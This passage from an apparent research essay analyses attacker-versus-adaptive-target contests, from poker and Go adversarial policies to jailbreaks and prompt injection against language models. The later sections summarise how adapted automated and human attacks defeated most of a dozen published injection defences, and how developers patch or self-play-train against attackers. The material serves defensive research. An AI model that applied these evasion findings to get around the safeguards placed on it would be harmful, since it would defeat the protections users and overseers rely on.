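In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) turn this kind of hedge into a method for very large games. The player has a model of the opponent, perhaps from watching an older version of the same program. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most, and never learns in advance which it will be. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is a *restricted Nash response*. Setting p to 0 gives ordinary minimax, and setting it to 1 gives the best response to the model. (Their p is the chance that the model holds, so the threshold of r = 0.2 above corresponds to p = 0.8.)

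Johanson and colleagues prove that such a response is also the best available for a given safety margin. The idea of a safety margin comes from McCracken and Bowling's *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, where a strategy is ε-safe if its worst result is at most ε below a safe value, here the value of the game. In the running example, sending m1 55% of the time is 0.1-safe, because it guarantees 0.38. Accepting that margin gains the attacker only 0.025 against a target that tosses a coin, but 0.125 against one that applies f1 90% of the time.

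Johanson and colleagues tested their method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They watched seven poker programs play, usually for 5 million hands each, and computed a best response to each program's observed play. They also computed restricted Nash responses, choosing p so that the worst-case loss was about 100 units per hand. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 units per hand. The table gives winnings against five of the seven programs, but its averages cover all seven and a near-equilibrium player.

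| Program modelled | Best response against it | Best response, average | Restricted response against it | Restricted response, average | Near-equilibrium player against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

The best responses did very well against the programs they were built for and badly against almost everything else. A60 is a terrible poker player, yet it beat all six best responses designed for other programs. The restricted responses gave up about three-quarters of the winnings from A60 and A80 but a much smaller share of those from the better programs, and they seldom lost much to any program.

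The near-equilibrium player averaged 56, about the same as the restricted responses. A player who had to use one counter-strategy against an unknown opponent would therefore gain little from the method. It helps when the player can find out which counter-strategy fits. Johanson and colleagues gave four restricted responses to a program that learned which worked best during a match of 1,000 hands. The program won more than the near-equilibrium player did against two competition programs that none of the four had been designed for. It did poorly when given four best responses instead.

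The trade-off is also more favorable in poker than in the running example. Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a little of the winnings against the model greatly reduced the worst-case loss. In the running example, each 0.01 of extra success against a coin-tossing target always lowers the guarantee by 0.04.

### Risking only what the target has given away

An attacker who plays many rounds may be able to exploit a weak target without dropping below the value of the game. The standard method comes from *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015). Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that such exploitation was impossible, then disproved their conjecture, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

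The method relies on *gifts*. An opponent makes a gift when it does something that isn't a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. The player keeps a running balance of gifts and never risks more than that balance.

The running example has no gifts, because the minimax mixture gets exactly 0.48 against both checks. But suppose the target also has a third check that lets through 70% of either message. A competent target would never use it, so the value of the game is still 0.48. If the target uses it against the minimax mixture, the attacker is 0.22 ahead. In the next round, the attacker can send m1 up to 85% of the time, which guarantees 0.26, so the two rounds together still come to at least 0.96, twice the value of the game.

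Ganzfried and Sandholm offer three ways to risk the balance. The first risks as much as possible in every round, as above. The second waits until the balance covers a full best response, which here takes two gifts because sending m1 every time puts 0.28 at risk. The third risks nothing until the end of the match.

In large games nobody knows an exact equilibrium strategy, so Jeary and Turrini adapted the three methods to protect the worst-case result of whatever strategy the player starts with. They tested them on six-card Kuhn poker, a very small poker game, in matches of 1,000 hands. Against an opponent who played at random, the starting strategy won £0.14 per hand. The player won £0.27 by spending the balance at once, £0.20 by waiting for a full best response, and £0.17 by saving for the end. Against competent opponents, the gains were tiny or zero.

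One opponent played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response for the other 900. Against it, the starting strategy lost £0.041 per hand, the player who spent gifts at once lost £0.035, and the player who saved them for the end lost £0.042.

A target might play badly on purpose to set a trap. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, warn that existing methods of exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to modelling errors and deceptive adversaries. With gift accounting, a target can still set a trap, but it has to give away value first, and on average it can't win back more than it gave away.

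In a game without gifts, an attacker can start exploiting its opponent by accepting a small total loss. If it is willing to lose 0.1 of a success over the whole exchange, for example, it could send m1 slightly more often than the minimax mixture does, and deviate further only if that brings more successes. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a player in a repeated zero-sum game can exploit weak strategies with "essentially no expected risk" by combining minimax with regret minimisation. Recent work on larger games also builds the safety check into each move. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), every strategy the player uses must stay above a fixed worst-case floor, even those meant to gather information. The agents in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) test each planned exploit against the best possible reply before using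 it.

### A scale from friend to foe

The targets considered so far either ignore the attacker's strategy or react to it perfectly. Ortega and Legg use a single number to describe every case in between, as well as targets that help the attacker.

Each side starts from a baseline strategy, Q, which it would follow if it knew nothing about the other. It can move to a different strategy, P, but pays a penalty for the distance, measured by relative entropy D. The combined objective is

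$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{success}(x, f)] - \frac{1}{\alpha} D(P_x \,\|\, Q_x) - \frac{1}{\beta} D(P_f \,\|\, Q_f)$$

where the subscripts x and f mark the attacker's and the target's strategies. The attacker tries to make J large, and α sets how freely the attacker can react.

The sign of β determines whether the target cooperates or opposes. If β is positive, the target also tries to make J large. If β is negative, the target tries to make J small, and the last term becomes a penalty on the target, much like the entropy penalty in robust control. The size of β determines how much the target can react. When β is near zero, the penalty for moving away from the baseline is so large that the target stays there, but it shrinks to almost nothing as β gets far from zero.

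For a given strategy of the attacker's, the target's best response has an exact form:

$$P(f) = \frac{Q(f)\, e^{\beta S(f)}}{\sum_{f'} Q(f')\, e^{\beta S(f')}}$$

Here S(f) is the attacker's average success against f. A friend shifts probability towards the checks that let more through, and a foe shifts it away from them. If the attacker always sends m1 and the baseline gives the two checks equal probability, the target applies f1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.7β)).

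The last two columns of the table give the attacker's best strategy if it commits first and the target then reacts.

| β | Chance of f1 if the attacker always sends m1 | Success of m1 | Best share of m1 | Success at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.485 |
| −5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.482 |

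The minimax mixture gets 0.48 in every row. A target that can react only modestly, at β = −0.5, already removes most of the attacker's advantage, and at β = −2 or below the attacker gains almost nothing by departing from minimax. Playing minimax therefore gives up at most 0.07 against hostile targets, but against friendly ones it gives up 0.28 at β = +2 and up to 0.42 as β grows.

Ortega and Legg prove that the two sides' best responses always have an equilibrium. In the equilibrium at β = −2, an attacker who can react freely would send m1 half the time and succeed 48% of the time. Only an attacker who can commit can get the slightly better 48.5%.

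The bandits that rewarded or punished a predictable player in the first section follow the same formula, with β at 0, 1, −1 and −2. Ortega and Legg also gave the player four levers, where the lever with the highest average payout was also the most consistent. With β near zero, the player should mostly pull the best-paying lever, and with a hostile machine it should mix. With a friendly machine it should stay with one lever, but as β rises the right choice becomes one of the more erratic levers. The machine can raise an erratic lever's payouts further, because shifting a wide spread of payouts upwards takes a smaller change in relative entropy than shifting a narrow one by the same amount.

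They also tried the model on a classifier, where the agent sets the boundary between two classes of points and the environment chooses the labels. This puts the reacting party on the attacking side. A slightly hostile environment, at β = −0.1, changed labels near the boundary. At β = −1 it flipped the labels, so a fixed classifier got nearly everything wrong. When the agent could react too, it did much better by randomising slightly among classifiers. With a friendly environment, both sides settled on a sharp boundary that matched nearly all the labels.

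### Testing whether a target reacts

All of this is only useful if the attacker can estimate β. Ortega and Legg suggest treating it as one more unknown with a prior, and updating on what the target does. They also propose a test that doesn't depend on their formula. Let π be the attacker's private strategy, meaning the probabilities behind the messages. If the target can't find out π, then once we know which message the attacker sent, π gives no further information about the target's response. In symbols, the mutual information

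$$I(\pi; f \mid x)$$

is zero. If it is above zero, the target must somehow be picking up the strategy itself.

An attacker could run the test by varying how often it sends m1 and comparing m1's success rates. Suppose m1 makes up 10% of its messages in some stretches and 90% in others. Against a target that ignores π, m1 succeeds equally often in both. Against one with β = −2, it succeeds about 62% of the time when it is rare and 36% when it is common. Telling those rates apart reliably takes perhaps fifty m1s in each kind of stretch, which means sending about 500 messages in the stretches where m1 is rare.

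The test has weaknesses. If the target changes for unrelated reasons, the attacker may mistake this for a reaction. Ortega and Legg note that learning a target's attitude over time requires extra assumptions, such as that the attitude stays constant. A target that merely counts past messages would also fail the test, although the best plan against it is a well-timed pattern rather than a random mixture. A strategic target might also hold back during a suspected test, but it would then let more messages through.

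*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods for modeling opponents can fail even when the opponent's strategy never changes.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a test for reinforcement-learning agents. The agent enters one of three rooms, each with two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In the green room, a friend guesses which box the agent will choose and puts the reward there. In the red room, a foe also guesses, but puts the reward where the agent is least likely to look. In the white room, the placement is random. The friend and foe both guess from the agent's past choices, giving more weight to recent ones.

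An agent should stick to one box in the green room and randomise in the red one. In the white room it only has to learn which box has the reward more often. The researchers trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each room. Both did well with the friend. A2C learned to choose at random where it needed to, and in all three rooms it came close to the best possible score for an agent without memory.

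Rainbow has no direct way to randomise, but during training it makes some random moves to explore. In the red room, it learned to walk into a wall and wait for one of those moves to push it left or right. This worked until the training schedule cut random moves to 1%, which made the agent nearly predictable again.

The test is easier than the attacker's problem because the agent trained in each room separately, so it never had to work out whether it faced a friend or a foe.

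### When interests partly agree

Suppose the target in the running example wants the message to get through just as much as the sender does. The table of success probabilities is then the score for both sides, and the game has three equilibria:

- The attacker sends m1 and the target applies f1, which succeeds 90% of the time.
- The attacker sends m2 and the target applies f2, which succeeds 60% of the time.
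- Both use their minimax mixtures, which succeed 48% of the time.

Minimax is the worst of the three for both sides. A friendly target can't adjust to a message it can't predict, so the sender should announce m1 in advance. Announcing m1 to a hostile target would cut the success rate to 20%.

An equilibrium strategy can fail if the other side is following a different equilibrium. If the attacker sends m1, hoping for the first equilibrium, while the target applies f2, hoping for the second, they succeed only 20% of the time, although both want the same thing. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, makes this criticism of Nash equilibrium, and criticises minimax for assuming that opponents will hurt the player even when it isn't in their interest. His alternative assumes that an opponent is rational with some stated probability and might otherwise do anything. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using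 Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, have the player set two numbers, one for confidence in a prediction of the opponent and one for how much risk to tolerate.

The attacker can also accept a higher risk of hostility when the target might be friendly. If the target is either perfectly friendly or perfectly hostile, sending m1 gains 0.42 over the minimax mixture against a friendly target and loses 0.28 against a hostile one, so the attacker should send m1 unless the probability of hostility is above 60%. The threshold was 20% when the alternative to a hostile target was one that tossed a coin.

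Many targets have goals that align with those of some senders and conflict with those of others. This is usual in *strategic classification*, the study of decision rules whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and those people want loans, so their interests largely align. Zrnic and colleagues' finding that both sides can do better when the people being classified lead depends on such overlap.

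An attacker can exploit the overlap by hiding among honest senders. Suppose the target can't tell them apart, gains 1 when an honest message gets through and loses 9 when an attack does. If everyone sends the same mix of messages and more than 90% of senders are honest, the target does best by letting through as much as it can. Honest senders and the target will then want to settle on m1 and f1, and an attacker who also sends m1 gets through 90% of the time. But if attackers grow to more than 10% of senders, the target does better by blocking m1, which works against honest senders as well as attackers.

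## Evidence from systems that adapt to their attackers

If the argument so far is right, an attacker's results should depend heavily on whether the target can respond. To check this against a real case, we need to know what the target could change, how fast it could change it, which side changed last, and what the attacker gained. Poker and Go programs are good places to start because both games are zero-sum and have clear scores. Language models are messier to study, but far more people attack them.

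### Poker: repairs between days of play

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, describes a match in January 2017 in which four professional poker players spent 20 days trying to beat a program called Libratus. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which players choose their own bet sizes. The professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool. Each got at least $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four, so they had good reason to look for weaknesses in the program.

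The professionals played 120,000 hands against Libratus and lost an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Libratus beat each of them individually. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips.

Libratus did have a weakness that the professionals could exploit. The game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve, so Libratus started from a solution to a simplified game with a limited set of bet sizes. In the first two betting rounds, it usually rounded any other bet to the nearest size in the set. Treating $101 as $100 does little harm, but rounding a bet that is far from every size in the set leads to a poor reply, and an opponent who finds such a bet can keep making it.

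Each night, Libratus reviewed the first-round bet sizes that the four players had used most that day, favouring those furthest from any size already in its strategy. It computed replies to several of them and added the ones that were ready by morning, so a weakness that a player found one day might be gone the next. Players could profit from a missing bet size only by using it often, which also made Libratus more likely to add it.

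The kind of repair mattered as well as the speed. Libratus used the players' bets to decide *where* to improve, but it mostly didn't try to exploit their habits. It computed a game-theoretic strategy for the missing part of the game, which works against any opponent. In the running example, a target that answers a run of m1s by switching to f2 for good leaves itself open to m2, while one that moves to its minimax mixture gives the attacker nowhere better to go. (Libratus also made some riskier repairs, tailored to a bet size the opponents favoured, but used them only while the opponents bet that size most of the time.)

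In later rounds, Libratus worked out a new, more detailed strategy during the hand. Earlier programs that did this assumed the opponent was following the program's own precomputed strategy, and an opponent can exploit that assumption by playing differently. Brown and Sandholm tested the assumption on three smaller poker games, where they could calculate exactly how much each method would lose to a worst-case opponent. They measured the losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

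| Method for the final betting round | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the precomputed strategy | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Recompute, assuming the opponent follows the precomputed strategy | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Recompute with protection against any opponent | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Assuming a fixed opponent gave the best result in one game and a very bad one in another. The protected method was never the worst of the three, and it cut the loss to less than a quarter every time.

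We can't tell from the match how much of the winning margin came from the overnight repairs, because there was no second match without them.

### Go: a superhuman player that stood still

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. Their attacker repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and, when planning ahead, predicted its moves by running KataGo's own network. They explicitly assume that the victim follows a fixed policy, as most deployed models do.

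The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game. It trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a new attacker against the patched version. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it.

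The attackers lose to amateurs at Go, but the ring trick is simple enough that one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records. Without computer assistance, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old attacker soon stopped working, winning none of 50 games against one of the retrained networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it started winning again.

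Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, testing later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. In one defence, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old design caused the vulnerability. The table gives the best ring-attack results I know how to compare fairly, which are those at high search settings.

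| KataGo version or variant | Defence against the ring attack | Positions searched per move | Newly trained attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network | Five months of training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network | A year of such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network | The same, plus positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
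| Tseng and colleagues' nine-round defender | Repeated training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Tseng and colleagues' transformer | A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps the defender. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by FAR.AI, reports that the attacker with a 65% win rate against KataGo's December 2023 network won only 27% of games when that network searched 65,536 positions per move. By comparison, searching 64 positions per move is enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

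The nine rounds are the closest example in Go of a contest between two adapting sides, and the side that had trained last usually won. With a modest amount of search, each new defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained against. The next attacker then usually learned to beat that defender. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker that had never met the earlier defenders. It beat the final defender in 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train that defender.

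Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders against known attacks. But what the defenders learned didn't carry over to slightly different rings, which a human would find no harder to handle.

It is less clear how many separate weaknesses there are. One attack on the December 2023 network didn't use a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also counts the fresh attacker's method as qualitatively new. KataGo's developer disagreed in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, saying that the method is still a ring attack. The paper by Tseng and colleagues also classifies it that way. If the developer is right, most of these results show one persistent weakness rather than a series of new ones.

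Human players still talk about that blind spot. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, a champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a 2026 livestream that people can beat top Go programs by playing messy, stupid-looking moves. This is his opinion rather than the result of a test against a particular network.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start (凤凰网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). Shin changed plans after losing the first game heavily (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). In the second, Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns. Shin could also rethink the approach between games, whereas a KataGo network stays the same unless somebody retrains it.

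### Language models: defences that move first

People attack language models in two main ways. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get the model to produce something its designers forbid. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user.

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. They used three kinds of automated attack, which use earlier results to improve later attempts, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers for most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

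| Type of defence | Examples | Success of an adapted automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

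The tests differ between defences, so the table isn't a ranking. Some defences did much better on fixed tests than they did in the table. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a standard set of attacks, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%.

On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least some human participants succeeded in every case. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since hundreds of people were trying. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken rather than how much computing that would take.

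Data Sentinel, one of the 12, trained its detector with a minimax objective to withstand adaptive attacks, but the attackers got past it in every case. As in robust control, a minimax guarantee covers only the attacks in the set it was defined over, and training may not achieve that guarantee. Nasr and colleagues say that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when it searches for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack it searches.

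All 12 defences stayed the same while the attackers tried to defeat them. In the running example, this corresponds to the attacker seeing the check before choosing a message, which raises the best guarantee from 0.48 to 0.60. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, also has the attacker move after the defender. It optimises its attacks against whatever defence is in place, and repeats the search if someone retrains a detector on those attacks. *AutoDojo* argues that this puts any defence based on spotting malicious text at a disadvantage, because the attacker always moves last.

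CaMeL and ROPE, the defences that held up best in *AutoDojo*, restrict where the model may get the details of an action, such as the address to which it sends an email, instead of trying to spot malicious text. Like a third check that stops both messages, such a defence loses little by moving first, because knowing about it doesn't help the attacker much.

### Patching after the first few attacks

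A company that runs a language model can watch for successful attacks and update its defences, much as Libratus did overnight, so the attacker doesn't necessarily move last. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this on jailbreaks. After seeing a few examples of an attack, the defender generates more like them and trains a guard model to block the whole family. This substantially reduced the success of both the attacks the defender had seen and some it hadn't, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests.

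The attacks in that benchmark didn't change in response to the patches, though, so the defender always had the last move. With a live attacker, the outcome depends on how fast the attacker finds new jailbreaks and how fast the defender blocks them. Suppose an attacker needs ten days to find a new jailbreak and the company needs one day to notice and block it. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for one day in every eleven, or about 9% of the time. If the attacker needs one day and the company needs ten, it's 91%. Patching quickly helps little if the defender is slow to notice attacks, and *Rapid Response* lists real-time detection as a subject for further research.

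### Training attacker and defender together

Developers can also train a model against an adapting attacker before release. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker that writes prompts and a defender that answers them, each adapting to the other. A reward model scores every exchange from −1 to 1. The defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. The paper proves that if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender scores at least 0 on every possible prompt, a score the paper counts as safe.

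If the defender has a safe reply to every prompt, such as a refusal, it can guarantee a score of at least 0 by always giving that reply, so its equilibrium score can't be lower than 0. If it averaged less than 0 on some prompt, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, and the pair wouldn't be in equilibrium.

This leaves three gaps. *MAGIC* (2026) points out the first, which is that the guarantee covers only the defender's average score. A defender that scores 1 on 19 of 20 answers and −1 on the other averages 0.9, but an attacker who sends the same prompt 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. *MAGIC* treats the contest as a game in which the defender replies after the attacker moves, and proves the stronger result that every answer the defender might give at equilibrium is safe.

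The second gap is that "safe" means whatever the reward model scores as safe. Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges of this kind can be unreliable because they are also models that attackers can fool.

Both proofs assume that training reaches an equilibrium, and this third gap looks the most serious, judging by the evidence from Go. Idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium in theory. But KataGo trained by self-play on an enormous scale, in a game with fixed rules and an exact score, and it still lost to a program that amateurs can beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an identical opponent made KataGo explore less. Language has far more possible moves than Go, so there's little reason to expect self-play to get closer to equilibrium there.

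Training against an adapting attacker may still help even if it doesn't reach equilibrium. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested its jointly trained models on a fixed set of prompts, and then against three published automated attacks, run directly on each model. Its best-performing method was significantly more robust than the alternatives, especially to attacks that produce readable text. But the attacks used their default settings, and Nasr and colleagues criticise this kind of test because nobody has adapted the attack to the defence.

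### What a test of two adapting sides would need

Apart from the poker match, nearly all of these results come from freezing one side and letting the other search for its best response. Wang and colleagues describe their win rates as a lower bound on KataGo's *exploitability*, meaning how much more than the game's value an ideal attacker could get against it. Exploitability is the right thing to measure for a model that its owner releases and never updates.

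Testing a frozen copy of a target that keeps changing can overstate or understate how well an attacker would do against the live version. A target that uses exponential weights, the no-regret rule, holds an attacker to about 0.50 over 10,000 messages. If it is frozen when it happens to apply f1 70% of the time, the attacker can get 0.69 by sending m1, so the test makes the target look much weaker than it is. The test makes the target that counted messages look stronger than it is. If that target is frozen while it is applying f2, the attacker can get at most 0.60, but an attacker who knows the counting rule can average 0.69 against the live version.

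The nine rounds of Go training are fairly good evidence that whoever moves last wins. The contrast between Libratus and KataGo is weaker evidence than it appears, because the programs differed in more than when they were repaired. Libratus computed approximate equilibrium strategies and protected itself against opponents who departed from them. KataGo did neither, so Libratus might have won even if it had been frozen.

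A proper test would let both sides update during the contest, with stated limits on computing power, the number of attempts and how often each side may change. It would record the attacker's success over time rather than only at the end, and how long each new attack took to find and how long it lasted. The same contest should also run once with the target frozen and once with the attacker frozen, to show how much adaptation contributed. The experiments on opponent shaping let both sides learn, but only in games with two moves.

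The target's mistakes with honest users have to count against it, or it could win by refusing everything. Attackers should also be penalized for failed attacks, as they are when a company closes accounts. The attackers should include people, and some attackers should be ones the target never faced in training, like the fresh attacker that Tseng and colleagues used.

The experimenters could give some targets the attacker's method and others only its messages, to find out whether a target responds to the attacker's strategy or only to past attacks. At least one contest should be small enough to solve exactly, as Brown and Sandholm's cut-down poker games were, so that they can compare the attacker's success with the value of the game.
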